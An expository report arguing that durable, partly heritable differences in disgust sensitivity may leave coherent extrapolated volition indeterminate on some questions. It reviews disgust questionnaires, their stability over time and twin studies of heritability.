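# Individual differences in disgust sensitivity and the coherence of extrapolated volition

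## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Disgust sensitivity is how easily and strongly a person feels disgust, as a lasting trait. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. Under CEV, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, wherever those wants agree. The argument is that differences in disgust sensitivity pose a problem for CEV. If people who feel disgust easily would still want different things from people who don't, however much everyone learned and reflected, then people would never reach the agreement CEV relies on for some questions, and the proposal would not settle what the AI should do.

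### Disgust and disgust sensitivity

*Individual differences in avoiding feelings of disgust*, which introduces a questionnaire on the subject, lists four parts of an episode of disgust: a feeling of aversion, a judgement that the thing is disgusting, nausea with a characteristic facial expression, and an urge to get away from it, literally or figuratively. Psychologists call the thing that provokes disgust an elicitor. In *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour*, Curtis, de Barra and Aunger (2011) list elicitors that seem to recur across cultures: bodily wastes and the insides of bodies; people who are sick, deformed, dead or dirty; some sexual behaviour; dirty places; certain animals; and certain foods, especially spoiled or unfamiliar ones. Anything that has touched one of these can become disgusting too. Disgust is more than distaste, the reflex that makes a person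 spit out something bitter. According to *The development and initial findings of a DISGUST scale*, disgust mostly works earlier, by stopping a person from putting the thing in their mouth.

The likely explanation for this odd collection is infection. Curtis and colleagues point out that all the basic elicitors can pass on disease, and that people respond differently to two matched stimuli when only one suggests disease. Germs are too small to see, and detecting them by falling ill is harmful, so natural selection would have favoured animals that reacted to reliable signs of them, such as the smell of rotting flesh. The reaction itself helps keep germs out. *Why do people vary in disgust?* (Tybur, Çınar and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tongue expels something that tastes disgusting and the lips clench at a disgusting smell. Above all, disgust makes people avoid touching the elicitor,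 and many pathogens spread by touch. Researchers therefore treat disgust as a central part of a "behavioural immune system", the behaviour that keeps infection out before the body has to fight it.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas held that disgust comes from culture, because people reject whatever doesn't fit their picture of the world, and Freud thought that people learned it. Curtis and colleagues reply that avoiding pathogens is much older than humanity, since rats gape after eating noxious food much as people do. That is a good reason to think the capacity for disgust is innate, but upbringing and custom could still affect what a person finds disgusting.

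It also leaves some triggers of disgust unexplained. People report disgust at cheating and deception, which, as *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* notes, have no obvious link to infection. Psychologists therefore often distinguish pathogen disgust, at sources of infection, from sexual disgust, at unwanted sexual contact, and moral disgust, at wrongdoing such as lying. One common questionnaire scores the three separately.

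Calling disgust sensitivity a trait means that people differ in it and that the differences last. Some authors prefer the terms disgust propensity or disgust proneness. Disgust also varies with passing states. In one experiment that Curtis and colleagues describe, people who hadn't eaten for 15 hours showed weaker facial expressions of disgust at disgusting food than people who had eaten, though hunger made no difference to their reaction to bodily wastes. Disgust also tends to be stronger in the first three months of pregnancy. Someone high in the trait may tolerate questionable food when hungry, but over many days will recoil more often and more strongly than most people.

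The gaps between people are wide. Curtis and colleagues report a web survey in which 38,845 people scored pictures from 0 to 5 for how disgusting they were. The pictures hinted at disease: one showed a packed underground carriage, another someone who was ill, another a dish of something resembling bodily fluids. Average ratings for the different regions of the world lay between 3.77 and 3.94. Individuals had an average standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the mean, of 0.83, so neighbours can easily differ by more than continents do. (A single round of ratings cannot separate the trait from a passing state, and for that one needs repeated measurement.)

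Neither end of the range is clearly correct. Tybur and colleagues observe that people high in disgust sensitivity avoid more activities, foods and other people that might infect them, and so miss any benefits these would have brought.

### What CEV proposes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does as he asked but doesn't help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred has decided on box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

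A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want after many more such corrections, if they knew more, thought better, had more of the character they wish to have, and had grown up further with other people. Under CEV, the AI would estimate this for all of humankind and act where the results agree. Idealization is the general term for imagining that a person's knowledge, reasoning or character has been improved, and then asking what that person would want.

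*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the reference site Arbital, illustrates the last condition with paperclips and pizza. Nearly everyone, suitably idealized, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. So the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not meddle with their pizza toppings.

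"Agreement" can mean two things here. *Convergence* means that different people's extrapolated volitions end up the same on some question. Yudkowsky's condition is *coherence*, which means strong and clear agreement among many extrapolated volitions that is not offset by strong disagreement. A few people who mildly disagreed would prevent convergence but not coherence. Volitions could also converge without being coherent. If everyone arrived at the same faint, self-contradictory wish, the AI would have nothing coherent to act on.

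One of Yudkowsky's conditions for acting is that "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". His explanation of this phrase is about whether anyone can predict humankind's future course, and has little to do with whether people agree. Later in the same document, he writes of leaving options open where people's volitions "do not converge", which could refer to either predictability or agreement. From here on, this report uses "convergence" to mean sameness between people.

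### Nora and Tom

Suppose a company grows meat from human cells. Adult volunteers donate the cells without being harmed, and the meat is as safe to eat as any other. Nora feels disgust easily. The idea revolts her, and she wants nobody to make or eat the meat. Tom seldom feels disgust. He may or may not try the meat himself, but he wants other people to be free to eat it.

Disgust was probably shaped by the need to avoid infection, but Nora feels it toward meat that poses no risk of infection. That is not unusual. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* describes psychological and cultural "extensions" of disgust to things with no inherent connection to pathogens. A similar dispute already exists over genetically modified food. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found that people higher in trait disgust more often favoured absolute restrictions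 on it. However, a tendency to feel creeped out by strange things, which they class as fear, explained the pattern better than disgust did.

Nora's preference is about what other people do. If she wanted only to keep the meat off her own plate, she and Tom could both have their way.

Nora's reaction also combines a feeling, disgust, with a value, her view that the practice is bad and ought not to happen. She could have one without the other. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. In their example, Mary wants cake but also wishes she did not want it. Nora might likewise regard her disgust as a nuisance she would be glad to lose. She and Tom would then differ in what they feel, but perhaps not in what they value.

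Nora might instead stand by her disgust. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, quote the conservative moralist Leon Kass, who wrote in 1997 about human cloning and IVF that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". Kass put the burden of argument on those who would dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition. If Nora agrees with Kass, she takes her disgust as evidence that growing the meat is wrong, and she and Tom disagree about values.

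Yudkowsky's remarks support both sides. He allows that people may want things they do not want to want. In another of his examples, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve while consciously believing that murder is wrong, and Yudkowsky denies that murdering Steve on Fred's behalf would help Fred. But he also writes that extrapolated volition works through the part of a person that looks at an imagined outcome and says "Yuck, I don't want that to happen". "Yuck" here stands for any rejection of an outcome, not only bodily disgust, so the passage doesn't settle whether Nora's response to the meat is more like Fred's repressed desire or his belief that murder is wrong.

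### The argument in five premises

The argument against CEV runs as follows.

1. People differ durably in disgust sensitivity.
2. These differences shape what people value as well as what they feel.
3. The resulting differences in values would survive idealization.
4. The surviving differences would prevent coherence on the matters concerned.
5. Where coherence fails, no non-arbitrary rule settles the choice.

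Therefore CEV is indeterminate on those matters.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice. A collective choice is *indeterminate* when reasonable aggregation rules give different results and the proposal gives no way to choose between them.

In the example, Nora feels disgust more easily than Tom and always will. Partly for that reason, she believes nobody should make the meat, and he does not. They would still disagree if they both had every relevant fact, as long as they liked to think, and the characters they wish they had. Enough people side with each of them, and care enough, that humankind has no coherent wish about the meat. The AI must still either allow it or stop it. It could follow the majority, give more weight to those who care more, or not interfere unless nearly everyone objects. Whoever prefers one of these rules has already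 made part of the choice about the meat.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a critic needs to refute only one. The steps are also easy to conflate, and some are stronger claims than they seem.

Premise 2 is a claim about causes. If easily disgusted people tend to hold certain values, the disgust may have produced the values, but people may also have learned to feel disgust at what they already thought wrong, or something else may have caused both. The argument depends on disgust being at least a partial cause of the values.

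Premise 3 concerns the kind of disagreement that is left. Many disputes rest on a mistake. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Johnny, who wants to worship Jesus, and Abir, who wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their desires might move closer together. Yudkowsky also expected knowledge and better thinking to remove a good deal of conflict. His essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* includes a conversation between Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, and Sally, who thinks it is right. They agree that at least one of them must be mistaken, unless they are choosing differently because of "in-principle unresolvable differences" in their moral outlooks. Defenders of premise 3 hold that Nora and Tom have differences of this unresolvable kind. The example of Nora and Tom supports this view a little because it stipulates that they have no dispute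 over safety or harm, but either could still be missing an argument that would change their mind.

CEV's defenders do not rule such cases out. Yudkowsky says the procedure does not force people's volitions to agree, and he accepts that the correct result might be that humankind wants nothing in the relevant sense. Arbital goes further and says that all humans are unlikely to have the same implicit moral questions, so two people might reasonably expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree.

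The difference between convergence and coherence matters in premise 4. Premise 3, if true, shows only that Nora and Tom do not converge. Whether humankind lacks a coherent wish depends on how many people agree with each of them and how strongly and clearly they hold their views. Someone could accept the first three premises and still think that people like Nora are too few, or people like Tom too indifferent, to block coherence.

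Premise 5 depends mainly on the word "non-arbitrary", since there are many rules for combining preferences. Refuting it would require showing that something in CEV, or something that both Nora and Tom accept, singles out one of these rules. Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion applies only to matters on which disgust divides people, so CEV could be indeterminate about the meat but still definite about the paperclips.

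No one seems to have published this argument as a whole. The first two premises draw on the psychology of disgust and the genetics of personality, and the third on a philosophical debate over whether fully informed people would want the same things. The fourth depends on what Yudkowsky wrote about coherence, and the fifth on the theory of collective choice. Some writers come close to parts of the argument. Muehlhauser and Helm say it is an open question for any proposal of this type how far values would converge under extrapolation, and the philosopher Pamela Robinson (2023) treats moral disagreement in general as a problem of method for aligning AI with human values. In online discussions of CEV, people have also worried that inherited differences in kindness would stop volitions from converging however much everyone learned, which is premise 3 with kindness in place of disgust.

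## How disgust sensitivity is measured

Psychologists mostly measure disgust sensitivity with questionnaires. People typically rate how disgusting they would find each item on a list of unpleasant things, and their ratings add up to a score. Most of the evidence for the first two premises of the argument comes from these scores, so it matters what is on the lists and how well the scores match what people do.

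### The Disgust Scale and its revision

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Clark McCauley and Paul Rozin published the Disgust Scale in 1994. To develop it, they asked people what disgusted them and sorted the answers into eight categories: food, animals, body products, death, breaks in the skin, sex, poor hygiene and moral offences. They dropped moral offences because ratings of them did not correlate with ratings of the other categories, according to Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius in *Microbes, Mating, and Morality* (2009). Haidt's team also added items on magical thinking, such as disgust at harmless food that looks like something disgusting.

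The finished scale has 32 items. Half are true-or-false statements, and people rate the other half as not, slightly or very disgusting, according to Olatunji and Broman-Fulks (2007) in *A taxometric study of the latent structure of disgust sensitivity*. With only four items in each category, people's answers within a category were not very consistent, and Haidt's team advised using only the total score.

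A more serious problem for this report is that two of the original scale's four items on sex ask whether something is immoral (homosexual activity in one, sex with animals in the other). Someone who answers "true" has reported a moral view, but not necessarily any disgust. If a study using the full scale found that disgust correlates with traditional sexual morals, part of that correlation would come from measuring those morals twice.

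The psychologist Bunmi Olatunji and colleagues revised the scale in 2007, removing seven items, including all four on sex. People rate each of the remaining 25 items from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 100, though Haidt (2007) prefers averages because they allow comparison between subscales of different lengths. Two extra statements don't count towards the score. One is about preferring to eat fruit rather than paper, presumably to identify people who answer without reading.

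The revised scale has three subscales. *Core disgust* (12 items) covers things like spoiled milk, maggots and rats. *Contamination* (5 items) includes sipping from an acquaintance's glass and being offered chocolate in the shape of dog droppings. *Animal reminder* (8 items) is mostly about corpses and damaged bodies. Its name comes from Rozin's theory that these disgust people by reminding them that humans are animals and will die.

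Tybur and colleagues doubt this theory. People don't generally avoid reminders that they are animals. For example, they call each other brave as a lion and treat pets as family. Rozin's theory also counts sex among the reminders, so people who are disgusted by corpses should tend to be disgusted by sexual things too. In a sample of 507 students, the correlation between the two was only .29. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no tendency to rise together, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.) Even that correlation nearly disappeared when the researchers controlled for pathogen disgust, which is disgust at sources of infection. All three subscales of the revised Disgust Scale correlated strongly with pathogen disgust, from .61 for animal reminder to .92 for core disgust, so the revised scale seems to measure mainly pathogen disgust.

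The scale may also measure things other than disgust. The same researchers count 13 of the 25 items as not asking about disgust directly. Going out of one's way to avoid a graveyard sounds more like feeling creeped out, never touching a public toilet seat could be a compulsion, and willingness to try monkey meat could be a taste for adventure. Feeling creeped out can be mistaken for disgust here, as it can in opposition to genetically modified food.

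### The Three Domain Disgust Scale

Tybur and colleagues built their own questionnaire to cover the sexual and moral disgust that the revised Disgust Scale leaves out. They asked 14 students and professors to list disgusting things, cut the 105 suggestions to 58, and had 160 undergraduates rate them. They then used factor analysis to find groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together, and interpreted the three groups that emerged as pathogen, sexual and moral disgust. Similar groups appeared among 300 students at another university and 1,118 adults from every US state.

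The final version has 21 items, seven each for pathogen, sexual and moral disgust, and people rate each item from 0 (not at all disgusting) to 6 (extremely disgusting). The pathogen items include stepping on dog poop and shaking hands with a stranger who has sweaty palms. The sexual items include hearing two strangers have sex, and the moral items include deceiving a friend and shoplifting a candy bar.

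The three scores are only loosely related. In the sample of 507 students, pathogen disgust had a correlation of .38 with sexual disgust and .17 with moral disgust. Women averaged 4.03 on sexual disgust and men 2.19, but on pathogen disgust the averages were 3.94 and 3.76. In the earlier sample of 300, people who cared less about others and were more willing to lie and cheat scored lower on moral disgust (a correlation of −.38) but no differently on pathogen disgust. "Easily disgusted" is therefore ambiguous, since Nora could recoil from sweaty palms and be no more disgusted than Tom by a thief.

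Some psychologists doubt that the moral items measure disgust at all. They think people call cheating disgusting only for emphasis. Tybur and colleagues reply that in brain scans, thinking about wrongdoing, incest and sources of infection activates some of the same regions. This is fairly weak support, because those regions, which include the amygdala, are also active in many other states.

How the researchers chose items also affects what the scores can show. They rejected suggestions such as drinking vomit as too extreme, and later excluded items about incest because nearly everyone found incest extremely disgusting. Items that everyone gives the top rating don't help tell people apart, but excluding them leaves out much of what people agree on. Anyone who looked only at the spread of scores would overestimate how much people disagree about what is disgusting.

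### Germ aversion

A third questionnaire covers disease. Duncan, Schaller and Park (2009), in *Perceived vulnerability to disease*, tested a list of statements on 1,539 students in Canada and the Netherlands, who marked their agreement from 1 to 7. The 15 statements they kept form two subscales. Seven measure *perceived infectability*, the belief that one catches illnesses easily, and eight measure *germ aversion*, discomfort in situations where germs might spread. The germ aversion statements describe, for example, disliking a pencil that someone else has chewed, washing one's hands soon after a handshake and, scored in reverse, being comfortable sharing a water bottle with a friend.

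Only germ aversion is much like disgust sensitivity. It correlated .55 with the original Disgust Scale, while perceived infectability correlated .22. The two subscales correlated only .30 with each other, so many people who hate chewed pencils don't think they are especially likely to fall ill. Their aversion might not go away if a doctor told them they had an excellent immune system.

### Being disgusted and minding it

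The Disgust Propensity and Sensitivity Scale–Revised consists of 16 general statements that don't mention specific elicitors of disgust. People rate how often each statement is true of them, from never (1) to always (5). The scale measures propensity and sensitivity separately. *Propensity* is the tendency to respond with disgust, and one of its statements is "I experience disgust". *Sensitivity*, on this scale, is how unpleasant a person finds being disgusted. Examples are worrying about passing out when disgusted and thinking that the feeling is bad for one's health or wellbeing.

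The labels are unfortunate, because most other researchers use "disgust sensitivity" for something close to what this scale calls propensity. But the distinction is useful, since a nurse might feel disgust several times a day without being bothered by it, while someone who rarely feels it might dread it. The distinction also matters for whether Nora would be glad to lose her disgust, because she has more reason to be glad if the feeling distresses her.

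People who are often disgusted also tend to mind it. *Validating the Italian Version of the Disgust and Propensity Scale-Revised* (2017) gives correlations between the two subscales of .54 in a Dutch sample, .66 with the English version and .67 with the Japanese. Researchers don't fully agree on which statements belong to which subscale. Four of the 16 moved from one subscale to the other between the Dutch and American studies, and the Italian answers fell into four groups, one about the fear of nausea.

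The questionnaire leaves out the elicitors to avoid overlap with measures of psychological disorders. According to *The Disgust Propensity and Sensitivity Scale* (2010), which tests the questionnaire against behaviour, other measures of disgust have this overlap, and it inflates the correlations between disgust scores and disorder scores. For example, a person with a compulsive fear of contamination will probably agree that they never touch public toilet seats, and so score higher for disgust because of the symptom that researchers want disgust to explain.

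The drawback of "I find something disgusting" is that people have to supply their own examples. Scores on different kinds of questionnaire also correlate only modestly. In a Portuguese sample, the *Perceived Vulnerability to Disease Questionnaire* validation study found correlations with disgust propensity of .34 for germ aversion, .31 for core disgust and .16 for contamination. The choice of elicitors also changes how strongly disgust correlates with political views.

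### Disgust or general anxiety

Disgust scores correlate with neuroticism, the personality trait of being easily made anxious or upset, but how strongly depends on the questionnaire. If the scores mainly measured neuroticism, Nora might only be a more anxious person than Tom, and some results with the Disgust Scale suggest this. In their 2018 review, Tybur and colleagues report correlations with neuroticism of .45 among 132 students who took the original scale and .46 among 247 who took the revision. Correlations are much lower for other questionnaires. For the Three Domain scale, the correlation was .15 among 300 students and mostly between .10 and .13 in larger samples. For germ aversion, it was .17 among 661 students and .12 among 878. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the Disgust Scale shares about 20% with neuroticism in those two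 samples, and the others mostly share between 1% and 3%.

The review attributes this to the wording of the items. Seven of the 25 items on the revised Disgust Scale ask whether something, such as a rat running across their path in a park, would "bother" or "upset" the person. People who are bothered by most things tend to agree with these items, whether or not the things described disgust them.

I think this is probably only part of the answer. Two of the eight germ aversion statements have similar wording, one about being bothered by uncovered sneezes and one about being anxious around sick people, yet germ aversion is only weakly related to neuroticism. Haidt's team also found a correlation of only .23 between neuroticism and an early form of their own scale. A direct test would change only the wording and keep the same elicitors. Either way, disgust sensitivity is not just neuroticism,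 though a high score on the Disgust Scale is harder to interpret than one on the Three Domain scale.

### Checks against behaviour and other people's judgements

People can be wrong about themselves, so researchers have compared questionnaire scores with other evidence. In *Individual differences in disgust sensitivity*, Rozin and colleagues (1999) gave 68 students 32 hands-on tasks two months after the students had filled in the Disgust Scale. The researchers recorded how far each student would go in looking at, touching, picking up and in some cases eating objects such as a cockroach, cremated ashes and the head of a freshly killed pig. Other tasks were unpleasant but not disgusting, such as imitating a chicken or holding a hand in ice water.

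Students with higher scores did less in the disgusting tasks. A combined measure of their behaviour correlated at .58 with the earlier scores, which is high for a personality questionnaire. The correlation was .71 with scores from a second questionnaire given straight after the tasks, but having just refused or picked up the pig's head may have influenced the students' answers. The tasks were also an imperfect measure of disgust, since embarrassment and a wish to please the experimenter affected what the students did.

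Other people can also see how sensitive someone is to disgust. Karinen, Tybur and de Vries (2019), in *Is My Disgust Showing?*, had 642 romantic partners, friends and acquaintances rate themselves and each other. The correlation between self-ratings and the other person's ratings was .66 for sexual disgust, .46 for pathogen disgust and .36 for moral disgust, although acquaintances showed no significant agreement about moral disgust. General impressions of character accounted for only 15% of the agreement on pathogen disgust, so the raters were mostly not guessing from those. They may have been remembering what the person had told them.

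In *Is There Functional Coherence across Systems in the Disgust Response?*, Goodling and McGinley (2023) exposed people to something disgusting and found changes in their bodies, behaviour and reported feelings. The three sets of changes were not correlated, so the people who reported the most disgust did not reliably have the strongest bodily reactions.

*Investigating the conservatism-disgust paradox in reactions to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ruisch, Boggs and colleagues, 2022) compared disgust scores with caution about COVID-19 in 901 Americans. Disgust scores correlated at .26 with the attitudes and precautions that people reported, but at .13 with how far they kept from others in on-screen scenes, such as choosing a spot on a crowded beach. The researchers suspect that the first figure is too high because the two questionnaires cover similar things. One disgust item, for example, is about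 avoiding a restaurant whose cook has a cold.

High scorers seem to differ in how they respond to a smell associated with pathogens, not in how sharp their senses are. *Disgust sensitivity relates to affective responses to-but not ability to detect-olfactory cues* (Tybur, Croijmans and colleagues, 2022) found that people high in pathogen disgust were no better at detecting such a smell.

### What the scores can show about Nora and Tom

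Suppose Nora averages 5 on the pathogen items of the Three Domain scale and Tom averages 2. The mean in the sample of 507 students was 3.87, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so Nora is about one standard deviation above the mean and Tom is about one and a half below it. Nora probably avoids more things than Tom does, and their partners could probably tell that she does.

Olatunji and Broman-Fulks tested whether people fall into distinct types by disgust sensitivity, using two samples of more than a thousand students each. They checked, for instance, whether the scores formed two separate peaks, and concluded that everyone has the trait to some degree rather than belonging to one of two types. Anyone who wants to count how many people are "like Nora" therefore has to choose a cut-off score.

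The scores also don't show what Nora and Tom value. The moral items come closest, but they are about wrongdoing itself. If Nora finds shoplifting more disgusting than Tom does, it may be because she thinks it is more wrong, in which case her values produced the score. The pathogen items avoid this problem because they are about mould, sores and body odour, but for the same reason they give no direct evidence of what she thinks other people should be allowed to do. For example, someone can find stepping on dog poop extremely disgusting without wanting to stop other people from keeping dogs.

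## How stable and how heritable the differences are

Premise 1 of the argument is that people differ durably in disgust sensitivity. One round of questionnaires can show that Nora is more easily disgusted than Tom today, but researchers have to test the same people again to find out whether she still will be in ten years. Twin studies estimate how much of the variation between people is associated with differences in their genes.

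### Stability over months and years

The premise requires differences in disgust sensitivity between people to last. If everyone became more easily disgusted by the same amount, the average would rise, but those differences would stay the same.

Olatunji, Cox and Cole (2020), in *The longitudinal structure of disgust proneness*, had 982 adults fill in the Disgust Propensity and Sensitivity Scale–Revised six times over five months. The scale measures the tendency to feel disgust and two kinds of distress at feeling it, one about bodily sensations and one about dwelling on the feeling. For each measure, they used a statistical model to divide the variance (the spread in people's scores) into a part that stays the same in every round and a part that changes. The unchanging part made up 68% to 82% of the variance, depending on the measure.

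But a person's score could hold steady for five months and still drift over the years as they have children, fall ill or take a job in a hospital.

In *The impact of maternal disgust sensitivity from pregnancy until 3 years postpartum*, Kaňková, Latifi and colleagues (2025) tested 163 Czech women in the first three months of pregnancy and again three years after the birth, a gap of almost four years. The link between the two scores, measured with a statistic much like a correlation, was .71 for the revised Disgust Scale but only .37 for the seven pathogen items of the Three Domain scale. Shorter scales give noisier scores, which may explain some of the difference.

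For comparison, *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports the stability of five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, in medical students. The average correlation was about .68 over three years and .56 over six. Disgust sensitivity is therefore about as stable as other personality traits when measured with the revised Disgust Scale, but considerably less stable when measured with the pathogen items.

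Scores from two sittings of a questionnaire wouldn't correlate perfectly even if nobody had changed. *Factor Structure, Reliability, and Validity of the Japanese Version*, which tests a translation of the Disgust Propensity and Sensitivity Scale–Revised, found agreement of .72 and .75 between scores four weeks apart. People's characters presumably don't change much in four weeks, so most of the shortfall must come from passing moods and careless answers. Compared with those figures, a correlation of .71 after almost four years is high.

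Nora's and Tom's scores on the pathogen items are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the correlation for these items is .37, we should expect a gap of only about 0.9 standard deviations four years later, and even a correlation of .71 would give a gap of 1.8. The gap could shrink this much without their characters growing more alike, because people with extreme scores tend to have got them partly by chance, so the real gap was probably smaller than 2.5 to begin with.

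### What happened in the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers see whether a frightening disease changes how easily people feel disgust. Fan, Tybur and Van Lange (2024), in *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed a Dutch panel four times between May 2020 and June 2022. Worry about disease fell from 5.00 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, but average pathogen disgust stayed between 4.68 and 4.77. A similar Dutch sample had averaged 4.82 a decade earlier.

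The same study separates each person's average across the rounds from their ups and downs around it. Scores from single rounds correlated .90 with the averages and .43 with the ups and downs. Squaring these correlations suggests that about 81% of the variance was between people and 18% was within them. The 81% figure is probably a little too high, because many people missed some rounds, and someone who answered only once has no ups and downs to measure.

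By contrast, *Concern about salient pathogen threats increases sensitivity to disgust* (Boggs, Ruisch and Fazio, 2022) found that two American samples from May and June 2020 scored 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations higher on the contamination items of the revised Disgust Scale than seven samples from before the pandemic. *The Impact of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Disgust Sensitivity* (Stevenson, Saluja and Case, 2021) similarly found that Australian students in lockdown scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on core disgust than earlier students had.

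These comparisons involve different people before and during the pandemic, so the samples may have differed in other ways. Boggs and colleagues retested 154 people from one of their earlier samples, and scores rose by only 0.14 standard deviations on the contamination items and 0.09 on the whole scale. Carr, Breese and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on disgust sensitivity*, retested 151 British adults and found no significant change in pathogen disgust. Schwambergová, Kaňková and colleagues (2023), in *Pandemic elevates sensitivity to moral disgust but not pathogen disgust*, tested 224 Czechs in the first lockdown and again 14 months later, when most restrictions had ended. They also found no significant change in pathogen disgust, although moral disgust was higher in the lockdown.

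The American study also found that disgust rose more in people who were more worried about catching the virus, so the differences between people did change a little. The study concludes that disgust sensitivity is not immutable. That seems right, but premise 1 doesn't require immutability, and a shift of 0.14 standard deviations is small compared with the difference between Nora and Tom.

### Age, pregnancy and illness

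Disgust sensitivity changes most in childhood. *Evolutionary, ontogenetic, and environmental origins of human pathogen disgust sensitivity*, a doctoral thesis, found that pathogen disgust rises through childhood and then levels off. Its data came from young people from a Honduran island and an international sample of adults. Women scored higher than men, but girls didn't score higher than boys.

The difference between the sexes may not last for life. Berthold, Bearth and colleagues (2025), in *Not so different anymore?*, combined data sets covering 28,059 people. Young women were more easily disgusted by food and more afraid of contamination than young men, but the gap was smaller or absent among older people. A difference between two people in their twenties may also fade by their seventies. However, comparing people of different ages can't show whether anyone changed, since the generations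 may have differed all along.

Researchers disagree about whether adults become more or less sensitive to disgust as they age. In the web survey by Curtis and colleagues, younger people rated disgusting pictures as more disgusting than older people did. Schwambergová and colleagues found that older people scored higher, most clearly on moral disgust. They point out that most studies with the opposite result included few people over fifty.

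The evidence on pregnancy is mixed too. Some earlier studies found that disgust is strongest in the first three months, which researchers explained as compensation for a weakened immune system. *Longitudinal changes in disgust sensitivity during pregnancy and the early postpartum period* (Dlouhá, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) followed 94 women and found that total disgust scores were lower in the first three months than in the next three or after the birth. The explanation has also become somewhat less convincing. According to *Association between Disgust Sensitivity during Pregnancy and Endogenous Steroids*, early pregnancy changes the immune system in complex ways and doesn't simply suppress it.

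Recent illness may raise disgust for a while. Dlouhá and colleagues found that in the first three months of pregnancy, women who had had an infection in the previous fortnight averaged 29.1 out of 48 on core disgust, against 25.1 for the others. They found no such difference later in pregnancy. It is unclear whether having a child lowers disgust. One Slovak study found lower pathogen disgust in mothers than in childless women, but the average scores of the women whom Kaňková and colleagues followed stayed between 49 and 52 out of 100 from pregnancy until the child was three.

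### How twin studies work

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have almost the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike in disgust sensitivity, that suggests a genetic influence.

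Sherlock, Zietsch and colleagues (2016), in *The quantitative genetics of disgust sensitivity*, applied this method to Finnish women. Pathogen disgust scores correlated .49 between identical twins (131 pairs) and .23 between fraternal twins (100 pairs).

The simplest version of the method splits the variance into three shares that add up to 1. *A* goes with genes. *C* goes with the shared environment, meaning whatever makes twins from the same home alike, such as their parents' habits. *E* goes with the unshared environment, meaning whatever makes them differ, such as separate illnesses and friends. Identical twins have both A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

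- Identical twins: A + C = .49
- Fraternal twins: ½A + C = .23

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = .26, so A = 2 × (.49 − .23) = .52. Then C = .49 − .52 = −.03, which is effectively zero, and E = 1 − .49 = .51. In the researchers' more elaborate model, genes accounted for 50% of the variance, the unshared environment for 50% and the shared environment for none.

With so few pairs, chance alone could move the simple formula's estimate of .52 by about .45 in either direction. The method also assumes that identical twins don't have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect disgust. If they do, the estimate for genes includes some of the effects of experience. E also includes measurement error. When a twin's answer differs from her sister's because she misread a question, the model counts the difference as an effect of the unshared environment.

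### What the twin studies found

The earliest twin study of the subject seemed to show that genes hardly matter. In 1987, Rozin and Millman asked 38 pairs of identical twins and 34 pairs of fraternal twins how much they would like to eat food that had touched something else, such as a cookie that had fallen on the ground. Identical twins were not significantly more alike than fraternal twins on any of the five questions, and Rozin and Millman concluded that family environment matters far more than heredity.

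Rozin and Millman's study was too small to support this. In their 2018 review, Tybur and colleagues calculated its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists, using twin correlations of .41 and .18 from a larger study of neuroticism. If the correlations for disgust are similar, Rozin and Millman had less than an 18% chance of detecting a genetic influence, so their failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

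Sherlock and colleagues studied 1,041 female twins, not all in complete pairs, and 170 of their siblings. Genes accounted for about half the variation in each of pathogen, sexual and moral disgust. The researchers also found a general genetic factor that raises or lowers all three together. Pathogen and sexual disgust had further genetic influences of their own, but moral disgust did not.

This suggests that some people inherit a tendency to be disgusted by many kinds of thing, even though the three scores are only loosely related. But people may also inherit a habit of choosing high numbers on questionnaires, which would produce a general factor too. We therefore can't conclude that Nora's genes make her recoil from both sweaty palms and thieves.

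Olatunji, Taylor and Zald (2019), in *Sex differences in the etiology of disgust sensitivity*, studied how unpleasant people find disgust, rather than how often they feel it. They tested 90 identical and 90 fraternal twin pairs. Among women, genes accounted for 40.1% of the variance and the unshared environment for the rest. Among men, they found no genetic influence.

It would be surprising if disgust were heritable only in women, and this study is weak evidence that it is. Its title calls the analysis preliminary, and since 55% of the participants were women, the study included at most about 80 pairs of men, only slightly more than the 72 pairs in Rozin and Millman's study.

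The largest study, *Genetic and environmental influences on disgust proneness, contamination sensitivity, and their covariance* (Tybur, Wesseldijk and Jern, 2020), included 7,199 twins and siblings of twins, with 1,411 complete pairs. Genes accounted for 34% of the variance in disgust proneness and 40% in contamination sensitivity, a trait linked to anxiety disorders. The two traits correlated .32. Overlapping genetic influences explained 54% of that correlation and unshared experiences explained the other 46%, with no contribution from the shared environment.

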